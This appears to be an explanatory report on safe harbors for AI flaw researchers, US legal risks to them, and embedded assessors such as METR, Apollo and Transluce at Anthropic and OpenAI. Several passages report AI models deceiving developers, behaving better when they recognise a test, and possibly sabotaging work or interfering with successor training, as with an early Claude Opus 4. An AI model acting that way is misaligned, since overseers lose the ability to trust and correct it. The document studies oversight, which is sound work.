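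The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, while he was showing that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The suspensions came without refunds and cost him hundreds of dollars. The paper withholds most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check them. Much of its evidence comes from conversations among colleagues who had gone ahead with their research, which leaves out the people a safe harbor would help most, those the rules had scared off.

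Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises, one legal and one technical. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, would treat their access as authorised, and would say so publicly if somebody else sued them. Under the technical promise, it would not penalise their accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

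At the time, Meta and Anthropic offered some protection to researchers who acted in good faith, but reserved the right to decide who had. A researcher about to publish findings that would embarrass a company can't put much trust in a promise that the company may interpret as it likes.

### The 2025 proposals

The following year, Longpre and colleagues made three wider proposals with a larger group of experts. The first is a standard report form with agreed rules for testers. Longpre and Appel explain that the form would record the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which company policies it violates. Vendors could then sort reports faster and recognise flaws that affect several products.

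The second proposal is that companies run reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, let people report flaws anonymously and protect them legally. A company would not take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This improves on "sole discretion" because the company would have to point to something the researcher did.

The third is a shared coordination centre. It would pass each report to everyone who needed it, including the model's developer and companies that had built products on it, and decide how long to wait before telling the public. For sensitive flaws, it would also handle vendors' requests for more time.

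People from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd helped write the 2025 paper, so its proposals are more likely to be practical. HackerOne and Bugcrowd also stand to gain, since they sell the kind of reporting system the paper recommends.

### What companies and platforms have adopted

OpenAI was the first company to respond. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", although the paper still described the scope as unclear. This is one of the clearest examples in the field of outsiders changing a vendor's rules.

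The Edinburgh survey gives a rough idea of how common legal protection had become by 2025. Safe harbor sections appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. That is about 54 vendors, or one in five of the whole sample. Some of those sections will cover only traditional security research. IBM (2025), for example, protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", which might not include checking a chatbot for racist answers. IBM also includes itself among those whom testers must avoid harming. The condition concerns how they carry out the test, but a researcher might worry that bad publicity counts as harm.

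On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research. It supplements the platform's 2022 statement for ordinary software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Companies no longer have to draft their own wording, and researchers can learn one set of terms, but the safe harbor protects researchers only at companies that adopt it. Such a statement is worth having in writing because, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, the law is unclear in places, even on whether a researcher's access to data amounts to a reportable breach.

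The FLARE-AI form and CERT/CC have improved coordination, but neither can make vendors act. The kind of centre proposed in 2025 could not do so either unless governments gave it some authority.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law in the United States

One of the two American laws that worry researchers most is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation and lets prosecutors bring criminal charges against them. A company might make such an accusation against someone who tests its AI model. When OpenAI tried to have the New York Times' copyright lawsuit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

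In 2022 the Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition refers to security flaws, so it fits poorly with testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. CyberScoop presents HackerOne's AI safe harbor as an attempt to get industry to offer similar protection to people who study AI safety and unintended outputs. Cohen and Sherrets say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the company has also urged the department to cover AI research explicitly. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

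The charging policy also leaves companies free to sue, so a careful researcher would want a safe harbor from the company too. The safe harbor alone can't prevent prosecution. Even with both protections, some tests would remain risky, because in some places it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, whatever the purpose.

The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Researchers petitioned for one covering AI "trustworthiness" research, which includes testing for bias, but IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that they did not get it.

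Researchers didn't get an exemption, but they did get a favourable reading of the law, though a court could read it differently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the Librarian acknowledged the benefits of such research. The Hacking Policy Council, which had campaigned on the issue, was pleased with the reasoning because it clarified that the usual techniques of AI trustworthiness research don't violate section 1201.

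The rules from that round took effect on 28 October 2024 and run for three years. The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. It has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until 22 February 2027. Any new exemption would start in October 2027.

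Courts are still deciding how broadly section 1201 applies. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 claim against SerpAPI, a company that copies Google's search results, but left Google free to try again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201* coverage. The case concerned commercial copying, not safety research, but it is mildly reassuring for testers because a large company's first attempt to use the law against unwelcome automated access failed.

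### The cost of reading every report

Vendors have a practical reason to keep their programmes narrow, since somebody has to check every report. Daniel Stenberg leads the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were AI-generated junk and that only about one in 20 had described a real flaw. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

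At that rate, a team that needs two hours to check a report will spend 40 hours checking reports for each real flaw it finds, before it starts on the fix. AI vendors have far more staff than curl, but they also attract more reports, and anyone who has had a strange conversation with a chatbot can file one.

The AI tools that produce junk reports also find real flaws, as Alt Security's work on MCP software showed, so banning AI-written reports would lose some valuable ones. Two vendors in the Edinburgh survey had rules on researchers' use of AI, which included asking them to disclose when it had helped with a report. HackerOne has since updated its conduct rules to deal with AI tools. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), written for people who build automated testers, calls this the first response from a major platform and warns that a careless tool can "poison the program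 for the next researcher". That worry is reasonable, because a reviewer who has read 30 invented flaws in a week will be slower to believe the next report, even if it is right.

Duplicate reports cause a different problem, because bounties generally pay only the first finder. Later finders go unpaid and may suspect that the vendor is lying about already having the report. Duplicates still have some value to vendors, because a flaw that several people have found, as may have happened with CoSnitch, needs fixing sooner.

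A standard form would help with both problems, particularly if it included the measure of frequency that Longpre and Appel want. Suppose a prompt injection works one time in ten. A reviewer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close a valid report as impossible to reproduce. If the finder writes that it worked in 11 of 100 attempts, the reviewer knows roughly how many attempts to make. Someone who made up a flaw would also have to make up these results, and further attempts would show that they were false.

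### Whether a safe harbor would shelter abuse

A person testing a model's safeguards and a person who wants a weapon can send the model requests for help that look identical. Vendors fear that anyone they catch making such requests will claim to be a researcher.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who never reported the flaw, or who used it against other people, would lose the protection. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* similarly excludes research done for extortion and advises people to ask before doing anything borderline. Judging conduct afterwards works well for the legal promise, because a company loses little by waiting to see what the person does before deciding whether to sue.

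It works less well for account suspensions. A vendor that sees someone extracting dangerous instructions has to decide at once whether to cut them off, before it can know whether they will report the flaw. If claiming to do research delayed a suspension, criminals would make the claim too. The safer version of the technical promise lets vendors suspend first, then requires them to offer a quick appeal and reinstate legitimate researchers. Researchers would lose some days of work, but attackers would gain nothing by posing as researchers.

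The 2024 proposal would also let universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies would know who the researchers were, as they do with embedded assessors, without choosing them. But companies might work only with a few friendly institutions, and many of the people who find flaws don't belong to one. The consumer group that tested Kumma and the reporters who retested Grok would probably have had to rely on the appeal.

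## Outside assessors admitted by agreement

Some researchers test AI models by invitation, under a contract that sets out what they may see. They can look for problems that no customer could find, such as a model misbehaving during training. For years, though, invited testers mostly saw a model just before release. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* covers a complaint by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models, about how little time it had with OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

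Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage comes too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons. A model can do damage inside the company long before launch, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers can't learn about those by questioning the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the first two reasons would hold no matter who did the testing.

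### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

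A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a separate assignment. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

| Assessor | Scope | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training, under Amodei's pledge | Nearly what Anthropic's risk team sees | Its risk assessments, with narrow redactions |
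| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; METR sets priorities within it | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports |
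| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | One report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one of these agreements. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to carry out the assessment. It can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

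Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic supplies METR with equipment and a workspace, and says evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Goodfire seems less independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

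Neither company has given an assessor the power to stop a release, but Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). They are right, since Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but was glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any.

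### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team would examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

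In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to Apollo's attempt to influence a decision while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale, a nonprofit safety group, concluded that the access was too narrow to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

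If Meinke has described the offer accurately, it is smaller than what OpenAI announced three weeks earlier. OpenAI could still add more, since Chen used the word "initial," but it promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" and records from its monitoring systems for the first of the assignment's two stages. The offer would also leave most of Apollo's questions unanswered, because nobody can tell how models behave in internal use from part of one training run.

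Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

The clearest results of inviting outside assessors so far are changes to documents. METR reviews some of the reports Anthropic publishes on the risks from its models. In March 2026, it reviewed two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second (METR, 2026).

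Two months later, METR (2026) found more serious weaknesses in Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to support much. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It again expected Anthropic to revise the report.

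The dispute over the August report matters more. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the speed of the company's overall progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

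The public wording summarized the central estimate fairly but left out the uncertainty, which was important at that level. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

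Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The threshold also concerns overall progress, which is harder to measure. So METR showed that Anthropic had sounded too sure in August, but not that it was wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

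Anthropic then changed its public position. In a securities filing at the beginning of November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had. The timing suggests that METR had some influence. Anthropic probably knew METR's view before either filing, since METR had been questioning its researchers since August. However, Anthropic based the change on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, and it did not credit METR. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue over understated risks.

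### The search for a changed product

All of this concerns what Anthropic told the public, and Claude's users would not have noticed any difference. Nobody has publicly credited the agreements of late 2026 with a product change, such as a delayed launch or a new safeguard. It is early to expect one, since Transluce's six weeks have only just begun.

Invited testers had some effect on products before these agreements. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI, a US government testing centre, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT's agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The fix was an ordinary patch, much like those that followed uninvited reports.

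A more ambiguous example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic released a later version, saying it had seen the same problem in its own tests and largely corrected it. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic would probably have corrected the problem anyway.

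METR also lists an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Any repairs would have improved a safeguard for Anthropic's internal systems rather than for a product.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after researchers raised safety concerns. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026) compares 15 outlets' coverage of the decision. The researchers may have been OpenAI's own, and the company did not announce its agreements with the four assessors until seven weeks after the cancellation. Without evidence that outsiders raised the concerns, the cancellation can't be counted as a case of invited testing changing a product.

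### Dependence on the company

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

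Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which ruled out a veto. METR's reviews also show that it will criticise a company that controls its access. That is only a partial answer, because METR has faulted Anthropic's wording and evidence but agreed each time that the immediate risk was low. It has not yet had to tell Anthropic in public that a profitable model was too dangerous to release, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

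Redaction is a more immediate problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely but had removed nothing. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, whereas METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR began that work two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public, so the assessment doesn't show how the promised "narrow" redactions will work.

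Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But the argument also suits Anthropic, and readers can't tell which redactions were necessary. METR wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the details public.

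Assessors have even more trouble using what employees tell them. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule may protect OpenAI from inaccurate hearsay, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Staff also have reason to be careful about informal conversations. 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees, accusing them of giving confidential information to outside safety evaluators without following its procedures.

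### Invited and uninvited scrutiny compared

Only an invited assessor could have found the difference between the two versions of the August report, because an uninvited researcher would have seen only the public sentence and could not have known that Anthropic privately doubted it. An assessor inside Meta might have learned about the flaws that its engineers were rushing to fix before Muse launched, though a contract might have barred the assessor from publishing them.

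Uninvited researchers have a much better record of changing products than assessors admitted by agreement, partly because they study products, while the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study models in training and the company's own safety work. A vendor can also respond to a finding about a searchable chat or an open database by switching something off or encrypting it, but it has no such fix for a finding that its research is speeding up more than it told the public.

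Publicity can also prompt quick changes, as when OpenAI removed searchable conversations a day after Fast Company wrote about them. METR's verdict on the models of mid-July came nearly four months later, when it published its review of the August report on 5 November. An assessor who finds something urgent can tell the company at once, but the public may hear about it late or not at all. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which outsiders have no other way to examine.

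The researchers who examined Recall, Muse and the FoloToy bear did not need a vendor's permission, so no vendor could narrow their assignment halfway through. But they ran legal risks that a contract removes, which is why safe harbor matters to them and hardly at all to METR. Other people could also repeat much of their work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, said of the METR agreement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

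Invited assessment and public scrutiny can support each other. Apollo, an invited assessor, appealed to public opinion when it complained about its access, and the complaint has a chance of working because journalists covered it. But companies could use a few chosen assessors as a reason to ignore everyone else. Transluce anticipates this in its announcement, writing that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other kinds of public oversight and that it will continue to do research in the open.
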